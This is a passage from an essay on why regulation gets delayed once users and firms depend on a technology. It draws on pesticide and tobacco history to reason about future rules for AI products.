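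A firm that has already moved into the favoured industry will pay more for the policy than one that has not, and the difference is twice the cost of moving. If moving costs 3, the firm will offer up to 6 more. Half of the difference is the cost of moving in, which the firm has already paid and no longer has to deduct from the policy's benefits. The other half is the cost of moving out, which the firm avoids if the policy stays. The official also asks for less, since ending the policy would waste money on a second move. Some officials would therefore refuse the policy to a firm that had not moved but grant it to one that had. If moving cost nothing, this effect would disappear.

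In a simpler example, a firm earns 10 without a safety rule and 6 with it, so the rule would cost the firm 4. The public would gain 7. If the side with more at stake gets its way, the rule passes.

Now suppose the legislature waits. The firm puts its money and staff into the unregulated product line and abandons the version that would have complied. It still earns 10 without the rule but would earn nothing under it, so it now stands to lose 10. The public's gain is still 7, and the rule fails only because waiting has reduced what the firm could earn under it.

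The result depends on how much going back would cost the firm. If it could rebuild the compliant version for 2, it would earn 4 under the rule and lose only 6, and the rule would still pass. A developer that has to add a test to its release process is closer to this case than one that has to withdraw its main product.

The assumption that the larger stake wins is often wrong. By Olson's logic, a firm with 4 at stake can defeat millions of people who share a gain of 7, in which case the rule would fail at either date. But if the technology caused enough harm in the meantime to raise the public's gain to 12, the rule would pass even after the firm had invested. Waiting defeats the rule only if the firm's stake grows larger than the public's and the legislature sides with the larger stake.

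Coate and Morris's model assumes that only the firm lobbies. If citizens could also organise and make offers to the official, the official would not adopt a policy that reduced the country's total wealth. The model also assumes that the official's priorities stay fixed, whereas real voters might respond to a costly policy by electing somebody less willing to trade public wealth for private gain. The model therefore fits issues that few voters follow.

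In the simple example, the late decision not to pass the rule is reasonable, because by then the rule would cost the firm 10 and give the public only 7. The loss came earlier, when the legislature passed up a rule whose benefits exceeded its cost by 3. *Policy persistence in environmental regulation* (2003) makes the related point that policymakers who look ahead may rationally delay changes to pollution standards, or make smaller ones, because changing a policy is itself expensive.

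Temporary measures can have lasting effects for the same reason. Coate and Morris consider an international lender that makes a loan conditional on the government going without a tariff for one period. The firm starts out in the industry that the tariff would protect, but without the tariff it moves to the other industry. Once the condition expires, the firm will not pay enough to get the tariff. Similarly, a temporary AI rule could outlast the political majority that passed it if firms built their products to comply. Economists have built separate models of optimal timing to study whether a government should act that early, when it knows least about the harms.

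### The case against harmful lock-in

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think that markets seldom get stuck with inferior technologies. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they accept that early choices have lasting effects and that people sometimes regret choices they made without good information. They doubt the stronger claim that people stay with an inferior option even though somebody knows, or knew at the time, of a better one that would have been worth the cost of adopting.

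Their main reason is that such a mistake is a chance to make money. In the adoption example, a company that owned technology B could pay the first two adopters a total of 9, after which B could compete with A without further payments. A's owner could make payments too, but B creates more value than A if many people adopt it, so B's owner could afford to bid higher. Adopters might also choose B from the start if they all knew the payoffs and expected many others to follow.

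Arthur's 1983 model rules out these possibilities by assuming that technologies are open to all and that nobody can set their price or promote them. Arthur noted that patentable techniques and trade secrets do not meet this condition. Many leading AI models are proprietary, so on this point the critics' account fits the AI market better than Arthur's.

Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the best-known examples of lock-in. One is the victory of the VHS video format over Sony's Betamax, which some writers had described as an inferior product winning because it happened to get ahead. But Betamax had the early lead, since Sony launched it in April 1975 and RCA began selling VHS machines in the United States only in the summer of 1977. The VHS machines could record for four hours, against two for Betamax, and within months they were selling better. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted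 VHS. Another example is the QWERTY keyboard, supposedly much slower than a layout that August Dvorak designed in the 1930s. Liebowitz and Margolis report in their 1998 survey that Dvorak himself, as a lieutenant commander, supervised the US Navy study often cited in favour of his layout.

These cases weaken the claim that an early lead settles a market. They are less informative about safety rules, because sales figures mostly reflect the choices of new buyers, who have no old machine to give up. A rule that withdraws an AI product affects people who have already adopted it. Liebowitz and Margolis wrote in 1995 that nobody had convincingly documented a market sustaining the kind of error they had in mind. Robin Cowan and Philip Gunby have since presented chemical pest control as a case of lock-in, however.

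Pierson replies that the critique has little force in politics, whatever its merits in markets. An entrepreneur can patent a better video recorder and sell it, but cannot patent a better law and collect the gains from everybody it helps. Liebowitz and Margolis partly concede this in the 1998 survey, where they accept that poor arrangements may last a long time if people cannot make voluntary, enforceable deals to replace them. They are also less confident about law than about markets. Their objection is therefore stronger against technical lock-in than against political lock-in.

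The distinction between avoidable and unavoidable errors is still useful for AI. A legislature that rejects a testing rule despite good evidence of harm makes an avoidable error. If the evidence appears only after firms have invested, the outcome may be just as bad, but the error was unavoidable because nobody could have justified the rule in time. This is the Collingridge dilemma, and better lobbying by the public would not have solved it.

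### Dependence on one model and dependence on AI

Users can often switch AI models with little effort. Chatbots accept ordinary language, so someone who moves to a competitor has little to relearn. A business that has built software on one model can often connect it to another, although it will have to retest the results and may lose some custom settings. In this part of the market, Liebowitz and Margolis's optimism seems reasonable.

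Dependence on AI in general can keep growing even while switching between models stays cheap. An insurer that processes claims with AI may stop hiring claims handlers, and after some years few of its employees will know how to do the work. Suppose that changing supplier costs the insurer 1 in any year, while going without AI would cost it 2 in the first year and 20 in the fifth. A rule that removes one unsafe model costs the insurer 1 whenever it arrives, so the insurer has little reason to help the developer fight it. But if no available model can meet a rule, the insurer has to go without AI, which costs ten times as much in the fifth year as in the first.

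Competition makes it easier to replace one AI model with another because a rival developer profits from the switch. A developer whose model passes a safety test gains customers when a competitor's fails, and may support the test for that reason. No company owns the option of working without AI, so nobody could expect to recover the cost of subsidising a return to it. Easy switching between models may even make customers more dependent on AI in general, since a customer who can always find another supplier has less reason to keep staff who can do the work without it.

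A regulator can therefore expect less resistance from users if it removes unsafe models while safe ones remain on sale. But if all the leading models shared a flaw and failed the test, users would have nothing to switch to, and enforcing the rule would take AI away from everyone who had come to depend on it.

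## Pesticides and the farms that depend on them

Farmers who spray their crops are more like businesses that deploy AI than casual chatbot users. They earn their living with a technology they buy from others, and many belong to well-established organisations. Unusually, spraying itself increased their dependence on insecticides, because it made pests harder to control by any other means.

### How insecticides made farmers need more of them

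The synthetic insecticide DDT first reached the United States in 1942. The National Research Council's *Ecologically Based Pest Management* (1996) describes how DDT and similar chemicals transformed farming after the Second World War, at first with no obvious drawbacks.

In Britain, insecticides were publicized well before they were widely used. *Turning DDT into 'Didimac'* (Clarke and Lean, 2022) estimates that they took about three decades to become routine across British farming. In 1953 farmers treated about 2.6 million acres with pesticides of any kind, out of 18 million acres of arable land, and sprayed only 346,000 acres with insecticides. Fruit and hop growers adopted the new products quickly, but cereal growers, who had generally tolerated some insect damage, took longer. Government advisers and chemical companies worked together to persuade and train farmers, because the Agriculture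 Act of 1947 had made higher output a national goal. Public policy therefore helped create the dependence that later governments had to deal with.

Regular spraying also changed the insects. The few pests that can tolerate a chemical survive and breed, so repeated use leaves a resistant population. Scientists in Sweden found house flies resistant to DDT as early as 1946. Many insecticides also kill the predators and parasites that would otherwise limit pest numbers. When researchers sprayed citrus trees with DDT to measure this effect, numbers of one pest, the California red scale, rose between 36-fold and more than 1,200-fold over several years. In another trial, trees treated once had a mite index of 2,303 after two and a half months, compared with 377 for untreated trees. California's citrus growers soon gave up DDT for this reason.

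Growers elsewhere responded by spraying more. Resistance and the loss of pests' natural enemies lead farmers to use more insecticide, which causes more of both, a cycle that *Neonicotinoids in global agriculture* (Bakker, Van der Werf and colleagues, 2020) calls the pesticide treadmill. Sudanese cotton growers sprayed about once a season in 1960–61 and eight times in 1980–81. In Nicaragua, applications rose from five a year in the mid-1950s to 28 by the late 1960s, while average cotton yields fell by 15 to 30 per cent. Many Nicaraguan growers could not simply cut back, because they relied on bank loans whose contracts specified which chemicals to use and how often.

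The pesticide treadmill differs from Arthur's model of competing technologies, in which each adoption makes a technology more valuable. Insecticides became less effective as farmers used them, but farming without them became even harder.

### Why growers seldom switch alone

The main alternative is integrated pest management, or IPM. Growers who use it inspect their fields, tolerate damage that would cost more to prevent than it is worth, and combine natural enemies, crop rotation and selective chemicals. *Sprayed to Death* (Cowan and Gunby, 1996) uses the theory of increasing returns to explain why chemical control remains dominant even though many people consider it inferior to IPM.

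*Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management* (Wolff and Recke, 2000) draws on that work to explain why tomato farmers in Ghana had trouble switching to IPM. One reason is that researchers have to adapt IPM to each crop and region, whereas a company can develop a chemical once and sell it in many countries. Research spending on chemical control has been about five times that on biological control. Farmers are also less certain about the results of IPM, whereas they can see dead insects after spraying. A farmer who experiments with IPM bears the risk, while the neighbours can copy whatever works. Some lenders are also reluctant to finance anything other than pesticides.

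Farmers also affect each other, since spray drifts and insects move between fields. Suppose spraying costs each of ten neighbouring growers 100 a season. If all ten stopped, the pests' natural enemies would cut each grower's pest costs to 60. But a grower who stopped alone would face costs of 150, because the neighbours' sprays would kill those natural enemies. So all ten keep spraying, although together they could save 400 a season. A rule that made everyone stop would benefit them all, but a grower who doubted that the others would comply might still oppose it.

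Cowan and Gunby's cases suggest what it takes to get out of this position. Bakker and colleagues describe the three cases from Texas, and Grist's *For farmers using pesticides is a lot like picking the wrong smartphone* describes the one from Israel.

| Growers | What helped or hindered a switch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton, Texas High Plains | Growers agreed to delay planting together, which reduced the need to spray | Quick return to IPM |
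| Cotton, most of the rest of Texas | State advisers reduced the cost of switching, and state law coordinated a short growing season | Return to IPM |
| Cotton, Trans-Pecos region of Texas | Growers had no means of coordinating and thought IPM too complex | Few switched |
| Citrus, Israel | The government banned aerial spraying of non-selective pesticides within 200 metres of groves and trained farmers | Return to biological control in the mid-1970s |

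Israeli growers also benefited from having used biological control successfully in the 1940s and 1950s. They began spraying heavily in the 1960s, when new pests arrived and insecticide drifting from cotton fields killed the helpful insects. Sudan addressed farmers' uncertainty by insuring early adopters of integrated pest management against crop losses. Growers there cut spraying from eight applications a season to three without losing yield.

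These cases partly answer Liebowitz and Margolis, who doubted that people stay with an inferior technology when somebody could profit from correcting the mistake. A company can patent and advertise an insecticide, but it cannot easily charge farmers for advice to rotate crops. The evidence that chemical control is inferior is weaker. Wolff and Recke assume that it is inferior in their analysis, and Grist reports that most American farmers already practise basic integrated pest management, such as checking for insects before they spray. Bakker and colleagues chose only cases with a documented escape from the pesticide treadmill, so their cases cannot show how often farmers escape.

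In all five historical cases, change came only after major crop losses. By then, many growers had their own reasons to want less spraying. Dependence on a technology can therefore weaken the support it creates if the technology starts to fail its users.

### From farm policy to public controversy

The main American pesticide law, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), dates from 1947 and requires manufacturers to register each product before they sell it. Congress first assigned registration to the Department of Agriculture, which was responsible for helping farmers. In the early years manufacturers had to submit little safety data, and officials mostly reacted to the applications they received.

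Political scientists call this kind of arrangement a subgovernment, in which a few legislators, officials and industry representatives settle policy among themselves with little outside interference. Christopher Bosso's *Pesticides and Politics* (1987) follows the American conflict over pesticides as it spread beyond such a group. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* brought the dangers of pesticides to wide public attention in 1962. New environmental laws, reforms in Congress and strong public support then gave critics a way into the policy process. In late 1970 President Nixon transferred the main authority over pesticides to the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). *Regulation of Pesticides by the Environmental Protection Agency* (Spector, 1975) attributes this change largely to public concern about the environment.

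Arizona suspended DDT use in 1969, and the EPA cancelled nearly all remaining American uses in 1972. By then, farmers depended on DDT much less. American use had fallen from about 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 13 million in 1971, most of it on cotton. Many cotton growers had already switched to organophosphates, another group of insecticides, as pests became resistant, so the ban cost farmers far less than one in 1959 would have.

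The DDT ban contradicts the simplest version of the constituency argument, in which every year of use makes a product harder to remove. But farmers largely replaced DDT with other chemicals, some of which were more dangerous to the people who handled them.

Nicaragua's experience is also hard to reconcile with the idea that resistance grows steadily. In 1953, after poisonings and deaths, the government banned methyl parathion, an organophosphate used on cotton. Cotton growers' associations and their allies forced it to lift the ban the same year, before the great expansion of cotton and the heaviest spraying. In 1982, when growers had been using insecticides for much longer, the revolutionary Sandinista government banned the group of insecticides that includes DDT. The comparison is loose because the two bans covered different chemicals, but it suggests that the growers' access to the government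 mattered more than how long they had depended on insecticides.

### Paying people who held cancelled products

When Congress rewrote FIFRA in 1972, it required the government to compensate people who held stocks of a pesticide that the EPA had suspended and cancelled. According to EPA's *FIFRA Amendments of 1988* (1988), farmers, dealers, distributors and manufacturers could claim their losses, up to the cost of the pesticide. The EPA also had to accept unwanted stocks on request and dispose of them at public expense.

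Compensation can weaken opposition to a ban by reducing people's losses. But this scheme gave the regulator a reason not to act, because cancelling a widely held product could leave it with a large bill. Ferguson and Gray (1989), in *1988 FIFRA Amendments*, write that such costs threatened the EPA's budget and could have thwarted its efforts to protect the public. Ferguson was general counsel of the pesticide manufacturers' association and Gray was an EPA attorney, so the concern extended beyond environmentalists.

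In 1988 Congress ended automatic payments for cancelled pesticides to everyone except certain end users, such as farmers, and moved the cost from the EPA's budget to a separate Treasury fund. It also made manufacturers take more responsibility for storing and disposing of cancelled products. The EPA has since invited claims for cancelled products containing the weedkiller DCPA. Congress has also made a different kind of payment since then, to buy out tobacco growers' production quotas.

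### The problem of old pesticides

FIFRA regulated new pesticides more strictly than those already on the market. As scientists learned about more kinds of harm, the government asked for more safety data, but mostly from manufacturers registering new products. In 1972 Congress told the EPA to re-examine all of the 30,000 to 60,000 existing products by 1976.

The EPA stopped work in 1976, after it found widespread fraud at a major testing laboratory and serious doubts emerged about its earlier reviews. Congress removed the deadline two years later. In 1984 the National Academy of Sciences reported that only 10 per cent of the pesticides in use had enough data to assess their hazards fully. The 1988 law set a new schedule that ran until 1997. Removing a product could also be slow. Hornstein (1993) reports in *Regulating Pesticides* that cancellation hearings lasted more than 1,000 days on average.

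An AI testing law that exempted existing models could likewise leave the most widely used models with the oldest safety evidence. A deadline for testing them would not solve this unless the regulator had the money and staff to review the results.

Farm and industry opposition explains only part of the delay. According to Ferguson and Gray, the main obstacle in the early 1980s was a lack of money, and the EPA kept adding to the data it required. By then the pesticide industry had reason to want the reviews finished, because critics would keep attacking its products as long as they could credibly call them untested.

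Reformers also bargained with the industry. In late 1984 and early 1985, environmental and consumer groups persuaded leading members of Congress to hold up a patent bill, which the industry wanted, until Congress acted on pesticides. The industry called this "blackmail", but it negotiated a package of reforms with a coalition of more than 40 groups. Both houses of Congress passed versions of the package by large majorities in 1986, then ran out of time to settle their differences. The law that passed in 1988 kept the review schedule and fees but left out disputed measures on groundwater and on farmers' liability for contamination, and critics nicknamed it "FIFRA Lite". The episode fits the constituency argument's prediction of later and weaker rules, although the industry had accepted a stronger bill two years earlier.

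### Who can sue a pesticide maker

If a regulator is slow to restrict a product, people who believe it has harmed them can sue the manufacturer. John Durnell sued Monsanto in Missouri in 2019, blaming his non-Hodgkin's lymphoma on about 20 years of using Roundup, a weedkiller traditionally based on glyphosate. A jury found that Monsanto should have put a cancer warning on the label, and awarded him $1.25 million.

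On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two. According to Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, the majority reasoned that FIFRA bars states from imposing labelling requirements that differ from the federal ones. This is an example of pre-emption, in which a higher level of government stops lower levels from making their own rules. The EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and a manufacturer may not change an approved label without the EPA's permission, so the majority held that a state could not penalise Monsanto for leaving the warning out.

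Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented. She argued that the federal requirement was FIFRA's general ban on misbranded products, which continues to apply after the EPA approves a label. On that view, Missouri's requirement added nothing to the federal one.

Scientists still dispute whether glyphosate causes cancer in humans. The EPA has consistently found that it is unlikely to, but the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as a probable human carcinogen in 2015. Hjelmaas expects the ruling to defeat the main claim in thousands of Roundup cases. The ruling applies to claims that a label should have carried a warning, but pesticide manufacturers can still face some other kinds of lawsuits.

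North Dakota and Georgia had already protected manufacturers in 2025 by passing laws that treat a federally approved label as an adequate warning. *Durnell* now gives manufacturers much the same protection nationwide, so these laws would matter mainly if Congress changed the federal rule. Farm groups had campaigned for such laws alongside Bayer, Monsanto's owner. The laws are therefore better evidence of a farm constituency's influence than the Supreme Court's ruling is, because the justices were interpreting a statute and did not depend on farmers' votes.

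The case also shows how a safety law can end up protecting the companies it regulates. If a federal agency approved the warnings on AI products and the law barred states from requiring any others, developers might gain a similar defence.

### Banning one product or reducing them all

Governments have removed individual pesticides when farmers had substitutes or when the harm was easy to see. Reducing the total amount that farmers use has been much harder.

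In 2018 the European Union banned outdoor use of seeds treated with any of three neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that plants absorb into their tissues. Neonicotinoids had become the world's most widely used insecticides since their introduction in the 1990s, and many farmers no longer had the skills or equipment to manage pests without them. The EU acted mainly because of harm to bees and other wildlife, before farmers had suffered the kind of crop losses that had ended earlier cycles of pesticide dependence. Farmers' dependence still weakened the ban, as several member states sought emergency permission to keep using the chemicals and some farmers and lobby groups pressed for exemptions.

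In June 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to halve the use and risk of chemical pesticides by 2030. The European Parliament rejected the proposal in November 2023 by 299 votes to 207. In February 2024, as farmers blocked roads in several countries, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that she would withdraw it.

This outcome fits the fourth premise of the constituency argument, that lawmakers give way to opposition or avoid provoking it. It is much less clear that the farmers' influence came from their dependence on pesticides. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised food and fertiliser prices, and in late 2022 member states asked the Commission to study the proposal's effects on food supply more closely. The protesters had many other complaints, including cheap imports from Ukraine, a planned trade deal with South American countries and, in Germany,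 the loss of a tax break on diesel. Lawmakers also faced European elections in June 2024.

Farmers also won concessions from Germany, which softened its diesel plan, and from the Commission, which relaxed a requirement to leave some land fallow. Neither measure restricted pesticides, so politicians were evidently responding to farmers' wider political strength. But the protests cannot fully explain the proposal's defeat either, because the Parliament had voted it down before they peaked. Farm organisations had been warning about lower yields since the proposal appeared. Dependence on pesticides probably gave farmers a reason to oppose the proposal, while their organisations, high prices and the coming election made lawmakers more willing to listen.

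The neonicotinoid ban is an imperfect comparison, since it came before the war in Ukraine and the rise in prices. But the two measures also required different changes from farmers. A farmer who loses one insecticide can often buy another and carry on much as before, while halving all pesticide use may require new skills, different crops and the cooperation of neighbours.

Insecticide use in Indonesian rice growing fell by up to 60 per cent after the government banned 57 pesticides, ended pesticide subsidies and trained millions of farmers in other methods. But Bakker and colleagues report that neonicotinoids have since contributed to new pest outbreaks and heavier pesticide use in Asian rice farming, which suggests that many growers have abandoned what they learned.

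## Tobacco growers, smokers and state budgets

Growers, manufacturers, smokers, and the governments that collected tobacco revenue all had a reason to want cigarette sales to continue. Smokers were by far the largest group, at about 42 per cent of American adults in 1965, but they seem to have delayed regulation the least. Manufacturers delayed it the most, often with growers as allies. State governments gained their strongest interest in cigarette sales late, by settling their lawsuits against the industry.

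### From the Surgeon General's report to a federal regulator

Evidence that smoking causes lung cancer built up during the 1950s. *Employing the Precautionary Principle to Evaluate the Use of E-Cigarettes* recounts that in 1959 Surgeon General Leroy Burney, the US government's chief public health doctor, called smoking a principal factor in the rise of the disease. In January 1964 an advisory committee to his successor concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Congress took another 45 years to give a federal agency broad authority over cigarettes.

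The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates advertising, moved much faster, and within six months of the report it adopted a rule requiring health warnings on packets and in advertisements. Manufacturers appealed to Congress, where legislators from tobacco-growing states held senior positions, and in 1965 Congress replaced the rule with a milder labelling law. The law required packets to state that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", but it required no warning in advertisements and barred the FTC from requiring one until mid-1969.

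The 1965 law also barred state and local governments from requiring any other health statement on packets. When Congress strengthened the warning a few years later, it barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the later provision blocked some lawsuits accusing manufacturers of failing to warn smokers, much as pesticide law now protects Monsanto.

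The table shows the main steps that followed the 1964 report. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and much of the food supply.

| Years | Proposal | Who resisted, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–65 | FTC warnings on packets and in advertisements | Manufacturers lobbied Congress, with support from tobacco states | A mild warning on packets only |
| 1969–70 | A ban on broadcast advertising | Manufacturers, until they offered to withdraw the advertisements themselves | A ban from January 1971, with wider limits on state action |
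| 1972–76 | Federal laws on consumer products and toxic substances | Manufacturers and their allies in Congress sought exemptions | Congress left tobacco out of both laws |
| 1996–2000 | An FDA rule claiming authority over cigarettes | Manufacturers sued | The Supreme Court rejected the claim by five votes to four |
| 1998 | A Senate bill with FDA authority, higher taxes and large payments | Manufacturers withdrew their support and advertised against it | The bill failed |
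| 2004 | FDA authority combined with payments to growers | House negotiators refused the FDA provisions | Congress paid the growers and gave the FDA no authority |
| 2009 | FDA authority alone | Philip Morris's main rivals and both North Carolina senators | Congress passed the law |

Cigarettes had been in mass use for decades before scientists established that they were harmful, so this history cannot show how the same rules would have fared before smoking became common. It is more useful for comparing the groups that resisted the rules. Manufacturers took part in nearly every dispute, and they had the money to take it to whichever institution favoured them.

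Opponents of tobacco regulation did not always stay united. By late 1997 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, faced state lawsuits, collapsing public support and a federal bill that would have let the FDA regulate it. Its new chief executive argued that the company was "out of alignment" with society, according to *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence*, a study of documents released through litigation, cites a 1999 presentation in which the company's staff said it was desirable to work with regulators on some scientific questions. Tobacco companies were still fighting the FDA in court at the time.

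Philip Morris later supported FDA regulation, and the 2009 law suited a market leader. Cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 could stay on sale without review, while new products needed the FDA's permission, much as Congress had once treated old and new pesticides. The FDA gained power to set product standards and demand disclosure, but it could not ban cigarettes outright or require the removal of all their nicotine. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation*, warned that the industry could repair its image by describing its products as "FDA regulated". But they counted the repeal of federal limits on state and local regulation of tobacco advertising as a real gain.

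### Smokers and the National Smokers Alliance

Tobacco companies knew that smokers were poor political allies. SourceWatch's *Tobacco Institute Public Smoking Program State Activities Division* quotes an industry speaker who complained that smokers had been "less than willing to stand up for themselves". The speaker also admitted that the industry had secretly formed a group called Commuters for Fair Treatment to protest against smoking restrictions on Massachusetts public transport.

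Companies tried to make up for smokers' silence by organising them. *The Tobacco Industry's Smoke Screen* (Christian Science Monitor, 1989) describes meetings where the audience signed up for a new local smokers' rights group. The companies then supplied the group with a hotline, newsletters about local laws, draft letters and preprinted postcards to officials. In Olson's terms, the companies were paying organising costs that no individual smoker had reason to pay.

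The largest such effort was the National Smokers Alliance, which campaigned across the United States from 1994 to 1999 against higher tobacco taxes and strict regulation. *Consent and counter-mobilization* (2007) describes it as a front group created by a public relations campaign and funded by the tobacco industry. Burson-Marsteller, the firm behind it, recruited members partly through paid young canvassers. Signing a canvasser's form takes a smoker almost no effort, so a long membership list is weak evidence that the members would have campaigned without the firm.

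In 1994 the Alliance helped with a California ballot measure that, according to SourceWatch's *Burson-Marsteller and the National Smokers Alliance*, would have overturned hundreds of strict local smoking laws. Voters rejected it by more than two to one. Fewer than one in five Californian adults smoked, so even if every smoker had voted for the measure, it would have failed without many other votes. The result shows that companies could not turn smokers' interests into a broader cause, but it is weak evidence of what smokers themselves wanted.

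Surveys are better evidence on that point. *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products* reports interviews with 678 American smokers a few months after the 2009 law passed. Most did not know about the new rules. Yet 72 per cent said they would support cutting nicotine in cigarettes to make them less addictive if nicotine was easily available in other forms. Such a cut would be a much stronger measure than any the FDA had imposed.

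About two-thirds of American adult smokers say they would like to quit, so many smokers have a reason to want controls. *Introducing oral tobacco for tobacco harm reduction* finds no organised smokers' lobby apart from the pro-tobacco lobby, and suggests that one reason is smokers' ambivalence about their habit. They know they are dependent, but they also like to see themselves as free. People with diabetes or cancer organise far more readily around their condition.

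Smokers' backlash never came, and cigarette taxes suggest that legislators seldom feared one. Nearly every American state has raised its cigarette tax since 2000, although each increase takes money directly from smokers and is among the measures they notice most easily. If fear of smokers had been a serious obstacle, taxes would have been among the hardest controls to pass.

### How the 1998 settlement gave states a stake in sales

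In the mid-1990s, states began suing cigarette companies to recover what they had spent through Medicaid on treating sick smokers. The lawsuits moved the dispute away from legislatures, where the industry was strong. In November 1998, the four largest manufacturers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states and the District of Columbia; the other four states had already settled separately. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* describes the agreement as a much weaker version of a deal that had collapsed in the Senate.

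The companies accepted limits on marketing and agreed to pay the states $206 billion over 25 years. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* describes this as the largest payment to the public by any industry in history. The payments continue after that for as long as the companies sell cigarettes. In the mid-2000s they were about $8 billion a year, according to *Permissive nicotine regulation as a complement to traditional tobacco control*.

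The size of each payment depends on how many cigarettes the companies ship in the United States. For each 1 per cent that shipments fall below their 1997 level, the payment falls by 0.98 per cent, before inflation and some smaller adjustments. A 10 per cent fall would therefore cut an $8 billion payment by about $780 million. Less smoking thus reduced the income of states that had sued because smoking cost them money.

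The states also gained an interest in which companies sold the cigarettes. Small manufacturers outside the settlement owed no payments, so they could charge less. States passed laws requiring those firms to set money aside for future claims, because a state that failed to enforce such a law could lose part of its own settlement payment. These laws helped protect the market share of the companies the states had sued.

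Many states and some counties sold bonds to get their settlement money immediately, then repaid investors with the settlement payments as they arrived. The sales raised tens of billions of dollars, and governments used much of it to close budget deficits or pay for construction. The issuers promised investors that they would not weaken the agreement behind the payments.

The bonds' effect on a state's interest in cigarette sales is less obvious. If a state sold its settlement payments outright, investors bore the loss when smoking fell faster than expected, and the state had already spent the proceeds. But California and New York backed some of their bonds with other state revenue, so their taxpayers might have to cover a shortfall. A state that had sold only part of its payments, or none, still had revenue that depended directly on cigarette shipments.

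In March 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading buyers of "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond. It warned that it might then be unable to make its next settlement payment to the states, due within weeks. Attorneys general from more than thirty states that had sued the company a few years earlier now helped protect its finances by asking the court to lower the bond, and the judge did so.

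The money may also have weakened public health policy, but this is harder to establish. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* compared states between 1999 and 2006 and found that higher settlement payments went with weaker tobacco control. This does not show that the payments were the cause, since other pressures on state governments were changing at the same time. *Cost-Effectiveness of Using Mass Media to Prevent Tobacco Use among Youth* notes that states severely underfunded smoking prevention despite receiving over $27 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes, but legislators may simply have preferred to spend the money elsewhere.

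The need for revenue can also give a state a reason to regulate. A higher tax reduces smoking somewhat, but usually not enough to reduce total tax receipts. A state that needs money can therefore raise it through a tax increase that also reduces smoking. It cannot do this through the settlement, because it cannot increase the payment it receives for each pack sold. The way a government collects revenue from a product may affect its support for regulation as much as the amount does.

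### Buying out the growers' quotas

Growers' interest in tobacco came partly from a federal programme. In the 1930s Congress set out to raise tobacco prices by limiting supply. Farms that grew tobacco received a quota, the right to sell a set amount each year, and growers voted periodically on whether to keep the system. The quota became a kind of property that families inherited, and by the end of the programme many owners no longer farmed and rented their quota to someone else. These owners could also lose income if fewer people smoked.

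In this respect, growers were more like Social Security recipients than like farmers who had bought insecticide. The growers' benefit came from the government, and voting on it regularly gave them practice in acting together.

*Smoking and the widening inequality in life expectancy* describes how tobacco companies mobilised southern farmers to block cigarette tax increases. R.J. Reynolds ran a "Pride in Tobacco" programme from the late 1970s, and in 1990 a Philip Morris publication urged North Carolinians to protect the state's crop from a tax rise. Growers were more sympathetic figures than cigarette executives, and they gave legislators a local reason to vote with the industry.

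Growers' influence is easy to overstate, though. *Strengthening tobacco control research* examines the thirteen states with the highest adult smoking rates in 2021, where the average was 17.2 per cent, against 12.6 per cent elsewhere. The American Lung Association gave all but one of them failing grades for tobacco policy. Explanations include dependence on tobacco farming, industry influence, ineffective local coalitions and state laws that prevent towns from adopting stricter rules. But several of these states, such as Michigan and Oklahoma, grow little or no tobacco, and North Carolina, the country's largest producer, is not one of the thirteen.

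By the late 1990s growers had less reason to support manufacturers, who were buying more foreign leaf. Quotas roughly halved between 1997 and 2004, and so did the income that quota owners hoped to protect. Some farm groups began to work with health organisations on a deal that combined FDA regulation with help for growers.

In October 2004 Congress abolished the quotas and paid the people who had held them. An owner received $7 for each pound of quota and whoever grew the tobacco received $3, both paid in ten annual instalments. Someone who owned a 10,000-pound quota and grew the tobacco personally received $100,000 in total. The programme cost about $10 billion, which the government collected from manufacturers and importers according to their market share. In return, manufacturers could buy American leaf without the price supports that had kept it expensive.

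The buyout quickly dissolved the growers' constituency. The number of American farms growing tobacco fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to about 16,000 in 2007. Those that remained sold under contract to companies and no longer had a federal benefit to defend. In 2009 North Carolina banned smoking in restaurants and bars, which would have been hard to imagine there twenty years earlier.

It is less clear whether the buyout helped the 2009 law pass. In July 2004 the Senate voted 78 to 15 for a package that included both the payments and FDA authority. House negotiators accepted the payments but removed the FDA provisions. In 2009 the Senate voted 79 to 17 for FDA authority alone, almost the same margin. Larger obstacles had disappeared by then, since Democrats controlled Congress and President Obama supported the bill, whereas the Bush administration had threatened to veto a similar one in 2008.

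The 2004 package may have been the better deal for public health, because growers' representatives had to accept regulation to get the money. Once growers were guaranteed payment, North Carolina's senators had nothing more to gain from supporting the FDA bill, and both opposed it. The buyout left growers with much less to lose, but it also removed their strongest reason to cooperate. Any plan to compensate firms that depend on AI runs the same risk.

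### Vapers, menthol smokers and elections

Electronic cigarettes, or vapes, created users who were more willing than smokers to defend their product. Many adults had quit smoking using flavoured vapes and feared that a ban would drive them back to cigarettes. In September 2019 the first Trump administration announced a plan to remove nearly all flavours from the market because they were popular with teenagers. Vapers rallied in Washington under the slogan "We Vape, We Vote", and a trade association circulated polling that suggested a ban could cost Trump votes in swing states. In January 2020 the FDA announced a narrower policy, which covered flavoured cartridges but exempted menthol, disposable vapes and the refill liquids that specialist shops sell.

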